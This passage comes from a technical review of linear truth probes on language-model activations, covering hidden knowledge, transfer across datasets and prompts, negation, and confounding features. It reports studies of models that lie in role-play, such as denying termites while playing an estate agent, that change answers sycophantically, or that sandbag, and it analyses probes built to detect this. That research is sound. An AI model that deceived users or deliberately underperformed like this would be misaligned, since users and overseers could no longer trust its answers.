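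The 4-billion-parameter model got 82 trials wrong, and the probe was right on 52 of them. But the probe's overall accuracy was 95.0 per cent against the model's 93.2, so it must also have been wrong on about 30 trials that the model got right. When the two disagreed, the probe was right less than two-thirds of the time. The activations did contain extra information, but any single disagreement was weak evidence of what the model had "really" concluded.

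#### Hidden knowledge as a better ranking

Gekhman and colleagues present much stronger evidence of a gap. They pair each correct answer to a question with incorrect ones, two answers at a time, and define knowledge of the fact as the share of pairs in which a given score ranks the correct answer higher. They say a model has hidden knowledge if a score that uses its internal activations ranks more pairs correctly than every score based on its output probabilities, by a statistically significant margin.

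The researchers scored answers by the model's probability of generating them, by that probability adjusted for the answer's length, and by its probability of judging them correct when asked. On the Volvo B58 question, the probe ranked all eight pairs correctly. The generation probability ranked 3 correctly, the length-adjusted version 2, and the probability of judging an answer correct 5.

The probe's average lead of 40 per cent, measured over about 1,700 questions, is relative. If the best output score ranked half the pairs correctly, the probe would rank 70 per cent correctly, not 90. Miscalibration of the kind seen in Qwen3-0.6B cannot explain this lead, because the ranking compares only answers to the same question.

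Other features of the output might account for part of the gap. A model is less likely to generate "Volvo Buses" when it could also write "Volvo", and the length adjustment does not correct for this. Asking the model to judge an answer avoids the problem, and this method gave the best output score for every model and type of fact. But the researchers read the judgement from the letters A, for correct, and B, for incorrect, and Villuri and colleagues found that models can connect letters to meanings badly. The models probably did not reverse the two letters completely, since the score did so well, but a weak connection could make the output look less informed than it is.

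The definition also covers every possible output score, and no experiment can test them all. The study tested three in detail, and a better prompt might narrow the gap. The probe's lead was smallest for Llama, for which asking the model to judge answers did far better than the other two output scores.

One finding is harder to attribute to the choice of score. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question. For 7.2 per cent of questions, no sampled answer was correct and the model gave the standard answer a probability below 1 per cent, yet the probe ranked every correct answer above every incorrect one. They compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue, when a person may fail to recall a name but recognise it at once. This would be a real gap between what a model represents and what it produces, but it would not require the model to hold a belief that contradicts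 its wrong answer.

The gap was smaller when the probe was used to choose an answer. The highest-scoring of the 1,000 samples was correct 23.7 per cent of the time, against 21.2 per cent when the model generated its most probable next token at each step.

Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) also argue that the direction matters, in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*. They identified one set of directions that indicates which option is probably correct and another that indicates which option the model will choose. Across eight benchmarks, the gap between knowledge and answers was larger when the two sets were less aligned, and aligning them during processing improved accuracy. This is good evidence that misalignment occurs, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement could have come from correcting the output scores alone. Villuri and colleagues set out to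 answer that question for their logic problems.

#### The exception of TruthfulQA

Cho and colleagues compared an internal score with an output score on four datasets, using the model Qwen2-7B. Their internal score depends on whether an answer's activation lies closer to the average for correct answers or to the average for incorrect ones. The output score is the probability that the model gives to "Yes" when asked whether the answer is correct. Both figures are AUROCs:

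| Dataset | Output score | Internal score |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.952 | 0.967 |
| FEVER (factual claims) | 0.931 | 0.963 |
| CSQA (common-sense questions) | 0.925 | 0.914 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.477 | 0.929 |

The two scores are close on the first three datasets, but on TruthfulQA the output score does no better than chance. A badly placed threshold cannot explain this. The internal score was trained on labelled answers, but that training gave it little advantage on the other three datasets. The activations must therefore contain information that separates TruthfulQA's correct answers from its incorrect ones and that this output score does not capture.

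This does not show that the model believes the correct answers. TruthfulQA's designers chose questions that lead people, and models trained on human text, into confident mistakes. Cho and colleagues suggest that the model's output on these questions reflects what it believes rather than what is correct. If so, the stated answer accurately reports a false belief, and the internal score measures something else. The probe may, for example, have learned to detect claims that people often repeat and often debunk. That would help explain why probes trained only on TruthfulQA did poorly on the other three datasets, with an average AUROC of 0.66 at best.

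Some of their checks rule out simpler explanations. Answer length alone gave an AUROC of only 0.54, and when they put phrases such as "To be precise" in front of the answers, a probe still reached 0.926 on unseen questions. But adding a phrase doesn't change the claim, so the test can't show whether the probe detects that an answer is correct or only that it isn't a well-known myth.

The size of the gap is also uncertain. In another comparison, Cho and colleagues report the same output score as 0.64 for the same model on TruthfulQA, against 0.94 for a linear probe. That reduces the difference from 45 points to 30, still far more than on any other dataset. They also found that pushing the activations along the learned direction while the model generated its answers lowered its error rate on TruthfulQA from 61 to 52 per cent. The direction evidently has some influence on the model's answers,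 which would be expected if it represented truth but might also happen if it represented popular myths.

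## Probes that fail on datasets, prompts and contexts they were not trained on

Cho and colleagues' TruthfulQA probes worked well on unseen TruthfulQA questions but poorly on other datasets, which is a common problem. Researchers usually test a probe on items held out of training but drawn from the same dataset, so the test items share the training items' format, subject matter and prompt. An activation contains thousands of numbers, so many directions can separate true from false statements within one dataset. Training finds one of them, and a high score on held-out items doesn't show whether that direction works elsewhere.

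In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a linear probe for LLaMA2-7b-chat on TruthfulQA. (This is a different team from the Liu and colleagues who sorted disagreements by confidence.) The probe classified 82 per cent of held-out TruthfulQA answers correctly, but averaged only 54 per cent on eight other datasets, where guessing would score 50. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 63 per cent accuracy on the same eight datasets.

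Such a probe will often contradict the model, even if the model's answers are as accurate on the new items as on the old ones. Suppose the model's stated answers are 90 per cent accurate on every dataset, and its errors are independent of the probe's. The formula for expected disagreement then gives 24 per cent on TruthfulQA and 47 per cent on the other datasets, and the increase comes entirely from the probe's lower accuracy.

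### Shifted thresholds, rotated directions and absent signals

On new data, a probe's score, w·h + b, can go wrong in three ways:

- *Shifted threshold.* If the new prompt adds the same vector to every activation, every score rises or falls by the same amount. The probe may then call almost everything true, or almost everything false, but its ranking and AUROC stay the same.
- *Rotated direction.* True and false statements still separate, but along a different direction from w. The old probe's AUROC falls, and it drops below 0.5 if the new direction points partly the opposite way.
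- *Absent signal.* No direction separates true from false statements in the new data.

Training a second probe on labelled items from the new data helps to tell these apart:

| Fault | Accuracy of old probe | AUROC of old probe | AUROC of retrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted threshold | low | high | high |
| Rotated direction | low | low | high |
| Absent signal | low | low | low |

A study that reports only AUROC cannot detect a shifted threshold. This matters for claims that a probe reading diverges from the model's stated answer, because they depend on how the probe classifies particular items and not just on how it ranks them.

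Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found a clear case of rotation. They trained a probe to separate deceptive from honest responses in role-playing scenarios, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then tested it on two sets of responses about insider trading and one about sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. The figures are AUROCs:

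| Test set | Probe trained on role-playing | Probe trained on the test set's own kind of data |
|---|---|---|
| Insider Trading Report | 0.706 | 0.936 |
| Insider Trading Confirm | 0.874 | 0.950 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 |

The second column shows that the activations contained the information in all three cases. The role-playing probe had learned a direction that didn't generalize. Yoo and Skapars then restricted the probe to between 8 and 15 of the directions along which the role-playing activations varied most. The probe was still trained only on role-playing, but its score rose by 0.22 on Insider Trading Report and 0.23 on Sandbagging. However, choosing those directions required labels from the test sets, which a researcher facing unfamiliar data would not have. The experiment also covered only one model and one training set.

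### Transfer from one task to another

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained a separate probe on each of seven datasets. The probes predicted whether the model's own answer was correct, which is slightly different from judging a statement someone else wrote. Probes trained on three sets of general-knowledge questions worked on one another's datasets, but probes for biology and mathematics generally did not transfer.

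They compared the probes' directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Most pairs were below 0.5. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports values closer to 0. It compared directions from school science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA in five models with up to 8 billion parameters. No pair exceeded 0.31, and most were within 0.17 of 0.

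A low cosine similarity is weaker evidence of a different truth direction than it seems. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, point out that activations barely vary along most of their dimensions, so two probes can have very different weights there without giving different verdicts. They propose a measure that takes this into account:

similarity = (w₁ᵀΣw₂) / √((w₁ᵀΣw₁)(w₂ᵀΣw₂))

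Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much they vary along each dimension and how the dimensions vary together. For example, if two probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3), their ordinary cosine similarity is −0.8, so they look almost opposed. But if the activations have a variance of 1 along the first dimension and 0.0001 along the second, and the two dimensions are uncorrelated, the adjusted similarity is 0.998, and the two probes' scores would be nearly identical on almost every item.

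The adjusted measure accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, against 56 per cent for ordinary cosine similarity. Some of this success follows from the measure's definition as the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. A high value means that the transferred probe ranks items much as a probe trained on that kind of data would.

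#### Training on many tasks

If a probe trained on one dataset learns a direction that is too specific to it, training on many datasets might help. Liu, Chen and colleagues collected 49 datasets, trained probes on 41 of them and tested on the other eight, which came from different kinds of task. Accuracy on LLaMA2-7b-chat rose to about 70 per cent, compared with 65 per cent when the model was simply asked. On Mistral-7b it reached 77 per cent, compared with 64 per cent for the better of two output-based methods. The variety of datasets mattered much more than the number of examples from each, since ten per dataset worked about as well as 800.

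Liu, Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that models contain a universal "truthfulness hyperplane", a single flat boundary between true and false. But they trained two types of linear probe on the same data, and the two scored 64 and 76 per cent on one set of news summaries, so they must have disagreed on at least 12 per cent of them. The models tested are now old, and later results are mixed.

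When Azizian and colleagues trained probes on six tasks and tested them on a seventh, the probes performed much worse than one trained on the seventh task itself. With the usual cut-off, they accepted an average of 34 per cent of the model's wrong answers and only 52 per cent of its right ones. The rate for wrong answers varied widely, reaching 69 per cent at the 80th percentile. A much stricter cut-off reduced the average for wrong answers to 9 per cent, but it also reduced the figure for right answers to 24 per cent, because the probes ranked answers badly.

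They also trained one probe on all seven tasks at once, and it did almost as well as the seven specialised probes. Adding the specialised probes' weights together worked about equally well. If seven directions are at right angles, their sum can succeed on every task because the direction for that task supplies the signal and the other six add little but noise. A single probe that works on many datasets may therefore combine separate rules rather than detect a general truth direction.

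#### General and specific directions

Ying and colleagues argue that there are both general and specific truth directions. They built sets of true and false statements of five types: true by definition, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a probe trained on any one type also worked well on the other four. This is better evidence of a shared direction than success after joint training, because the probe had no labels from the types it was tested on. But Gemini-3-Pro wrote four of the five sets, so those four may also share stylistic features.

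The same probes did barely better than chance on sycophantic lying, which Ying and colleagues define as changing an answer to match a user's stated belief. Their AUROC was about 0.55, so their readings would be poor evidence that a sycophantic model secretly knew better. Yet a probe trained on examples of sycophantic lying detected new ones almost perfectly, and so did a probe trained on all the datasets together.

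Probes trained on the other truth types transferred better to sycophancy in base models than in chat models, which developers have further trained to act as assistants. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, these probes reached 0.74 in the base version and 0.62 in the chat version.

To separate general from specific directions, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the domains, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this. After removing four general directions, they trained a new probe on each domain. Each new probe was still accurate on its own domain, but its accuracy on the others fell towards chance. A probe trained on one dataset probably learns a blend of general and specific directions, so it transfers well only if the general part dominates.

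### Typos, unusual word order and translation

The studies above trained a probe on one kind of data and tested it on another. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, instead trained and tested each probe on text altered in the same way, so a direction learned on different data can't explain their results. They took true and false statements and added typos or stray punctuation, translated them into French or Spanish, or rearranged them to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*. For most of these changes, they measured how unfamiliar the altered text was by how low a probability the model assigned to its words.

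On the original true-or-false statements, all the methods had an AUROC of at least 0.96 with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They separated true from false less well as the altered text became more unfamiliar. The probability that the model gave to "true" deteriorated faster (standardised slope −0.64) than the linear probe (−0.43). A gap between probe and output could therefore widen on such text because the output deteriorates faster. The output was slightly more robust in larger Llama models, but a non-linear probe on the 70-billion-parameter model deteriorated very quickly (slope −1.53), so in larger models a gap may instead arise because the probe deteriorates faster than the output.

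Haller and colleagues also looked separately at the multiple-choice questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form. The probes' AUROC started higher on these questions but fell at least as quickly when the text changed. So a correct answer to the clean question doesn't guarantee that the model's activations will clearly mark the same fact in a garbled version. This looks like a missing signal, or at least a weakening one. But typos and scrambled word order are somewhat artificial tests, and they may stop a model from understanding a sentence without changing what it knows about the subject.

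### Premises and instructions

The text around a statement can change a probe's reading of it. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, using pairs of sentences such as the premise "Four children are playing in some water" and the hypothesis "The children are wet". They compared a probe's reading of the hypothesis alone with its reading after the premise, after an unrelated premise, and after a string of random characters. They used versions of Llama 2 and OLMo with 7 or 13 billion parameters.

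A probe's reading for a hypothesis should change when a relevant premise is added, but not when an unrelated one is. Schouten and colleagues therefore calculated an error score by dividing the change caused by an unrelated premise by the change caused by a relevant one. For example, if the reading is 0.4 for the hypothesis alone, 0.8 after the relevant premise and 0.5 after the unrelated one, the error score is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25.

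Relevant premises changed the probes' readings, but irrelevant text often did too, and sometimes a relevant premise moved a reading the wrong way. The errors varied with layer, model and data. In a separate experiment, Schouten and colleagues moved the model's representation of a premise along the probe's direction, and the reading of the hypothesis changed. This suggests that the direction has some role in the model's inferences, even though a probe's readings along it are imperfect.

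An instruction can also affect a probe without adding any information about the statement. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained one probe on plain statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." and another on the same statements with "Is the following correct?" in front and "Answer:" after. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two probes' directions were almost at right angles for simple facts. At some layers, the plain-statement probe performed much worse on the versions with the question.

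When Poulis and colleagues kept the question "Is the following correct?" but left out the word "Answer", the probe's direction stayed close to the one for plain statements. Replacing the question with the meaningless phrase "Green table running bright" while keeping "Answer:" changed the direction, though by less than the question and "Answer:" did together. One plausible explanation is that the model is about to reply after "Answer:", so the probe may partly read the coming answer, whereas almost anything could follow a plain sentence. They did not examine the models' outputs, so their results can't confirm this.

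The instruction improved some kinds of transfer. A probe trained on sums with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple statements about cities without the instruction and 1.0 with it. For sums with two operations, transfer was weak without the instruction, but the average AUROC rose to 0.96 with it. The meaningless phrase did not have this effect, so instructions do more than disturb the probe. Still, a researcher who trains a probe on plain statements and then compares its readings with a model's answers to questions may be comparing results from two quite different settings.

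### When the model's assessment has changed

A probe's reading may change in a new context because the model's judgment changed, not because the probe failed. If a model rates "The children are wet" as more likely after the premise that they are playing in water, the probe's reading should rise too. To show that a probe reading and a stated answer diverge, one must therefore take both from the same context. Otherwise, the reading might reflect what the model represented before the premise, while the answer reflects what it concluded afterwards.

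A gap between a probe reading and an answer is harder to interpret when a prompt asserts something that contradicts what the model learned in training, then asks about a consequence of it. The model might accept the assertion for the sake of the conversation, or rely on its own estimate that the assertion is false. Schouten and colleagues score errors separately for these two policies, because no probe that responds to premises can satisfy both. A reading that seems to contradict the answer may just reflect the policy that the answer didn't follow.

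Adding irrelevant text is a clearer test, but a change in the probe's reading could still come from either the probe or the model. Random characters might shift the activations so that the old threshold no longer fits, or they might distract the model and change its judgement. If a probe retrained in the new context gives the same reading as the old probe gave without the added text, the old probe was probably at fault. If the retrained probe's reading differs and the model's stated answer has also changed, the model's judgement has probably changed.

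The sycophancy experiment has a similar ambiguity. Ying and colleagues first recorded the model's answers to science and mathematics questions. They then asked again as a user who claimed relevant expertise, such as a PhD in mathematics, and gave an answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted this as a lie. But an expert's opinion is evidence, so the model might have changed its mind. Comparing the two answers can't distinguish this from telling the user what they wanted to hear.

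### Probes that transfer to question answering

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* provides the strongest contrary evidence. It trained probes on simple statements about six topics, including cities, animals and inventors, then applied them to Llama-3.1-8B as it processed questions and answers. The probes transferred to multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, to trivia, to questions about a supplied passage and to summaries of news articles. They did almost as well when three of the five worked examples in a multiple-choice prompt were wrong as when all five were right.

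On the multiple-choice questions, the probes trained on simple statements generally ranked answers better than probes trained on questions from the same set, which is unusual. One possible reason is overfitting, because the probes trained on the questions had only about 4,000 training items for activations of 4,096 numbers each. The retraining test can therefore mislead, since a retrained probe can do badly even though the signal is present.

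The study also used a probe to filter 20 sampled answers to each trivia question, and 55.3 per cent of the samples were correct. The probe accepted 80.3 per cent of all the samples, and 64.1 per cent of those it accepted were correct. These figures imply that about four in five of the answers it rejected were wrong, so its disagreements with the model were usually justified, but that it also accepted about 65 per cent of all the wrong answers. Some of the wrong answers may also have been unlucky samples.

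Much of the conflict with Azizian and colleagues comes from different standards of success. They tested whether a transferred probe could match one trained on the target task, while *Probing the Geometry of Truth* mostly tested whether it beat chance. A probe that improves accuracy by nine points but accepts most wrong answers could beat chance and still fall short of a probe trained on the target task. The tasks also differed. Many of the successful transfers involved recalling facts or checking a supplied text. Azizian and colleagues also found good transfer among sets of factual questions, and their clearest failures involved biology and mathematics. Poulis and colleagues found that transfer also weakened as statements required more steps to check.

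Training data may matter too. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* used affirmative and negated statements on several topics, which should make it harder for a probe to rely on a feature of one dataset. The two studies also probed different layers, and Poulis and colleagues found that how well a probe transfers can depend heavily on the layer.

Greater model capability is a less convincing explanation for better probe transfer. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* found more consistent truth directions in more capable models, but it compared them using negated sentences. It tested question answering on only one model, and Azizian and colleagues found poor transfer in the instruction-tuned version of that model.

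## Negated sentences

If a probe tracks truth as a model represents it, and it classifies "The earth orbits the sun" as true, it should classify "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" as false. This is the simplest test of transfer, because the negated sentence requires no new fact. In formal theories of belief, as Levinstein and Herrmann point out, anyone with a degree of belief in a statement also has one in its negation. A probe's failure on negated sentences is therefore harder to explain away than a failure to transfer from trivia to mathematics.

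### Probes that do worse than guessing

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes for the 60-layer model LLaMA 30B. They trained the probes almost entirely on affirmative sentences, leaving out one topic, then tested them on that topic and on negated versions of its sentences. About half of the negated sentences were true, so guessing would score about 50 per cent.

They then trained new probes with extra data. To test on negated facts, for example, they added the affirmative facts and 550 labelled negations of sentences about companies. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

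| Test sentences | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81.0 | 82.1 | 82.6 |
| Negated facts | 37.3 | 37.3 | 40.8 |
| Negated facts, extra training | 60.1 | 56.8 | 52.6 |
| Companies | 74.2 | 76.6 | 72.2 |
| Negated companies | 43.1 | 46.0 | 55.5 |
| Negated companies, extra training | 59.6 | 62.9 | 56.7 |

A badly placed threshold cannot explain an accuracy of 37 per cent. If a probe ranks sentences well, the worst threshold gives them all the same label and scores about 50 per cent. To do much worse, the probe must rank at least some false sentences above true ones.

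Levinstein and Herrmann suggest that a probe might learn a feature such as "true and contains no negation". But a probe that detected exactly this would classify every negated sentence as false, and so score about 50 per cent. A probe unaffected by "not" would classify each sentence and its negation the same way, and score about 18 per cent on the negated facts. The actual probes scored between these two figures, so they probably responded to "not", but too weakly.

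### How a failed probe creates a hidden belief

Suppose a probe assigns a probability of 0.95 to "The earth orbits the sun" and 0.80 to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", because "not" lowers its reading only slightly. A researcher asks the model whether the negated sentence is true, and the model correctly answers no. If the researcher trusts the probe's reading of 0.80, the model will seem to secretly believe that the earth doesn't orbit the sun. The researcher could find the mistake by checking the affirmative sentence, since the probe gives both sentences a high probability.

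Such a probe would produce many of these contradictions. If a model answers 95 per cent of negated questions correctly, the probe is right on 37 per cent, and their errors are independent, they disagree on about 62 per cent of the questions. The model is right in 97 per cent of those disagreements. A researcher who knows the correct answers would notice this at once, but would miss it when using the probe on questions that nobody can answer.

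### One direction for truth and one that flips

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offer a geometric explanation. They collected true and false sentences on six topics, such as the locations of cities and the meanings of Spanish words, and negated each one by inserting "not". They then recorded the activations of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct at the last token of each sentence, in layer 12, and approximated each activation as

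h ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·s·t_P

Here μ is the average activation for sentences of the same topic and polarity. The number τ is 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and the polarity s is 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, which points from false to true in both kinds of sentence. The vector t_P points from false to true in affirmative sentences but from true to false in negated ones. Bürger and colleagues chose t_G and t_P to minimise the squared error of the approximation.

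True and false affirmative sentences separate along t_G + t_P because s is 1, so a probe trained only on affirmative sentences learns roughly this sum. True and false negated sentences separate along t_G − t_P instead.

For example, suppose activations have only two dimensions, μ is zero, t_G is (1, 0) and t_P is (0, 2). A probe trained on affirmative sentences learns the weights (1, 2):

| Sentence | True? | Activation | Probe's score |
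|---|---|---|---|
| The earth orbits the sun | yes | (1, 2) | 5 |
| The sun orbits the earth | no | (−1, −2) | −5 |
| The sun doesn't orbit the earth | yes | (1, −2) | −3 |
| The earth doesn't orbit the sun | no | (−1, 2) | 3 |

With a threshold of zero, the probe classifies both affirmative sentences correctly and both negated ones incorrectly. A probe with t_G alone as its weights would classify all four correctly.

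The score of a true negated sentence is

(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

so the outcome depends on which vector is longer. If t_P is longer, the probe ranks negated sentences backwards. If the two are equally long, it can't tell true negated sentences from false ones, and if t_G is longer, it transfers correctly. Real probes don't learn exactly this sum, because training also responds to other variation in the activations, but the formula shows why the same training can produce all three results.

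When Bürger and colleagues tested the directions on topics left out of training, t_G had an AUROC close to 1 on both affirmative and negated sentences. t_P had an AUROC close to 1 on affirmative sentences but close to 0 on negated ones. They found a similar two-dimensional pattern in five other models.

### Training on both kinds of sentence

The average of t_G + t_P and t_G − t_P is t_G, so training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences should largely cancel t_P, the direction that flips. But the 550 negations that Levinstein and Herrmann added made up only about 3 per cent of the sentences they used to train the probes for negated facts, which may be why the probes improved so little.

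Bürger and colleagues trained their classifier on balanced data. They first learned t_G, then a direction that distinguishes affirmative from negated sentences, because the two kinds need slightly different thresholds. The classifier was right on 93.9 per cent of sentences about unseen topics. An ordinary linear probe trained on the same data was right on 94.6 per cent, so for simple sentences the balanced data probably mattered more than the method.

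The special method did better on lies that LLaMA3-8B-Instruct told in role-playing scenarios. In one, the model plays an estate agent selling a house with termites to a buyer who asks about pests. The method correctly classified 93.8 per cent of 104 clear lies and truthful replies, compared with 79 per cent for the ordinary probe. These lies are plausible cases of real divergence, since the prompt mentions the termites and the reply denies them. But the test excluded another 104 replies that were ambiguous or didn't fit the scenario, and the method correctly classified only 59 per cent of the 18 ambiguous lies.

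The classifier's learned threshold did not always transfer to a new topic. True and false sentences about cities separated perfectly along t_G, but the classifier misclassified about 200 of them, all false sentences labeled as true, such as "The city of Bijie is in Indonesia". It made the same kind of error on negated sentences about cities.

### Changes from layer to layer

Poulis and colleagues trained probes on affirmative sentences about cities at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". From layer 4 onwards, the probes ranked true affirmative sentences above false ones almost perfectly. But on negated sentences, the probes in layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, which means they ranked nearly every false sentence above nearly every true one. Probes trained the same way in the middle layers ranked negated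 sentences correctly.

The relative sizes of t_G and t_P changed with this. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth, and t_G for about 10 per cent. This variation grows with the square of a vector's length, so t_P was about twice as long as t_G, as in the worked example. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33 per cent. By layer 16, t_G was larger and t_P was shrinking. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction picture describes a transitional stage of processing, not a fixed property of how models represent truth.

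They say the early probes mainly capture polarity. But a probe that detected only whether a sentence contains "not" would score all negated sentences alike, so its AUROC would be 0.5, not 0. A better explanation may be that the early probes detect whether the city and country belong together. Paris and France do, so such a probe would correctly accept "The city of Paris is in France" and wrongly accept "The city of Paris is not in France".

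Other evidence also suggests that models combine "not" with the rest of the sentence gradually. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traces how Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B complete prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The models first carry information about "not" to the position of "amphibian". In the middle layers, attention (the mechanism that moves information between tokens) then passes on a representation of the whole phrase, and this representation favours words such as "mammal".

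Not every model recovers by the middle layers. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested probes two-thirds of the way through OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B. Probes trained on affirmative sentences about cities still ranked negated ones largely backwards, with results equivalent to AUROCs of about 0.18 and 0.16. Probes trained on negated sentences ranked them almost perfectly, so the information was present but along a different direction. Laubrock's probes read the position just before the model replied "True" or "False", so they may have partly detected the coming answer. Poulis and colleagues' main test used plain sentences instead.

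### Whether the model or the probe is at fault

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* attributes the failure Levinstein and Herrmann found more to the model than to the probe. The researchers trained four types of probe on affirmative sentences about each of six topics and tested them on negated sentences about the same topic. The probes succeeded on none of the six topics in Llama-2-7B, four in both Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The four types performed about equally well in all but the weakest models, which suggests that a more sophisticated probe would not have helped much.

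However, the researchers counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so a probe barely better than guessing would pass. A probe could therefore succeed on all six topics and still be unreliable on negated sentences.

They also tested only one layer of each model. For the two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, they used layers 12 and 13, close to where Poulis and colleagues found t_G and t_P equally strong in the instruction-tuned version. Deeper layers might have given better results, so some of the apparent differences in capability could arise because the models finish processing "not" at different layers.

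The choice of layer is a less convincing explanation for the failure in LLaMA 30B, because Levinstein and Herrmann tested layers 52 to 60, and even a model that was slow to process "not" should have finished by then. Some models probably represent negated sentences less consistently than others. If so, a gap between a probe's reading and the model's answer is even weaker evidence of a hidden belief, because even the best probe could not detect a consistent judgement that the model never formed.

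### When the model's answer is wrong

The gap can also arise because the model mishandles negation when it answers. Zhou and colleagues gave six open-weight models 648 pairs of prompts, one with a negation and one without, and compared the scores of two possible completions. The models preferred the right word in 92 to 97 per cent of the prompts without a negation, but in only 45 to 58 per cent of those with one. For example, they would complete "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird".

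Yet adding the negation shifted the scores towards the right word in 95 to 98 per cent of the pairs. The models were responding to "not", but often too weakly to change the answer. Zhou and colleagues then blocked the later layers from drawing on most of the earlier words in the prompt. Starting the block at the best layer for each model raised accuracy on negated prompts to between 64 and 69 per cent. They conclude that the later layers promote words associated with the negated concept, which can outweigh the correct processing.

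The study did not use truth probes, but a probe on the middle layers might well detect the right answer when the model's output is wrong. That would be a real gap between what the model computes and what it outputs. The gap would likely come from competition between two processes in the model, which does not require a hidden belief.

Laubrock found that several base models judged negated sentences poorly, although probes trained on such sentences could separate true from false almost perfectly. After further training as assistants, the models answered correctly. Other base models, from the Qwen3 and OLMo 3 families, judged the sentences perfectly without that training. Because the gap between probe and answer closed when the models learned to answer questions, it looks more like a failure to use information than an attempt to hide it.

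### What a negation test can certify

A useful negation test measures AUROC separately for affirmative and negated sentences, and also checks whether the probe gives opposite verdicts to each sentence and its negation. An ideal detector of each of the following features would produce these results:

| What the probe detects | AUROC, affirmative | AUROC, negated | Opposite verdicts? |
|---|---|---|---|
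| Whether the words belong together | 1 | 0 | never |
| "True and contains no negation" | 1 | 0.5 | only if the affirmative sentence is true |
| The absence of "not" | 0.5 | 0.5 | always |
| Truth | 1 | 1 | always |

A probe that only detects the word "not" can still give opposite verdicts on a sentence and its negation, so checking for opposite verdicts is not enough. Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained without labels often learn to detect "not" in this way. AUROC is not enough either, as the 200 misjudged sentences about cities show. The test must also use the same layer as the divergence claim, since a probe at layer 20 may pass even when one at layer 7 fails.

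A probe that fails the test gives no reliable evidence of what the model believes about negated sentences. Passing rules out features that don't change correctly with "not", but it doesn't rule out common belief. People who accept a claim usually reject its negation, so adding "not" would flip the reading of a probe that detects common belief, just as it would for one that detects truth. Levinstein and Herrmann note that Azaria and Mitchell's scientific facts include the claim that humans have five senses, which is widely believed but not clearly true. A probe that detects common belief would label this claim true and its negation false, and so pass the test.

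## Features that accompany truth in the training data

People believe most of the true statements in a typical dataset and few of the false ones, so the labels alone can't determine whether a probe learns truth or common belief. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this with an image classifier trained on photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier that uses only the ground can label all of these photographs correctly, but it will label a cow on a beach as a camel.

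### Two features that fit the same labels

Suppose the activations carry truth, T, which is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and a second feature, F, which is also 1 or −1. A linear probe computes

score = aT + bF

If F equals T for every training statement, the score is (a + b)T, so the training data constrain only the sum of the two weights. A probe with a = 3 and b = 0 fits exactly as well as one with a = 1 and b = 2. Training tends to favour whichever feature makes the larger difference to the activations, and that may not be truth. The probe with a = 1 and b = 2 would give these results:

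| Relation of F to truth in the test data | Scores of true statements | Scores of false statements | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| F accompanies truth | 3 | −3 | 1 |
| F varies independently | 3 or −1 | 1 or −3 | 0.75 |
| F is the opposite of truth | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The probe scores perfectly on data like its training set and reasonably well on data where F varies freely. On data where F is opposed to truth, it contradicts a truthful model on every item. Its AUROC there is 0 because F outweighs truth in the probe's score, although truth still contributes, since a is positive.

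Levinstein and Herrmann list many candidates for F. A probe might detect whether a statement is true and commonly believed, true or asserted in textbooks, true and socially acceptable to assert, or true and easy to verify online. It might also detect whether some particular person believes the statement. A probe that had learned any of these features would have scored well on the datasets they used.

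Researchers can rule out some candidates by choosing better statements, such as popular myths, which separate truth from common belief. But this requires statements on which truth and the other property differ, with labels that nobody seriously disputes. To separate truth from acceptance by scientists, researchers would need to know of false claims that scientists accept. Levinstein and Herrmann also give examples of statements that are too debatable or ambiguous to label, such as "France is hexagonal" and the claim that a $15 minimum wage would raise unemployment. Excluding such statements keeps the labels accurate but leaves many candidates in place. If researchers mislabel a widely believed falsehood as true, a detector of common belief will fit the labels better than a detector of truth.

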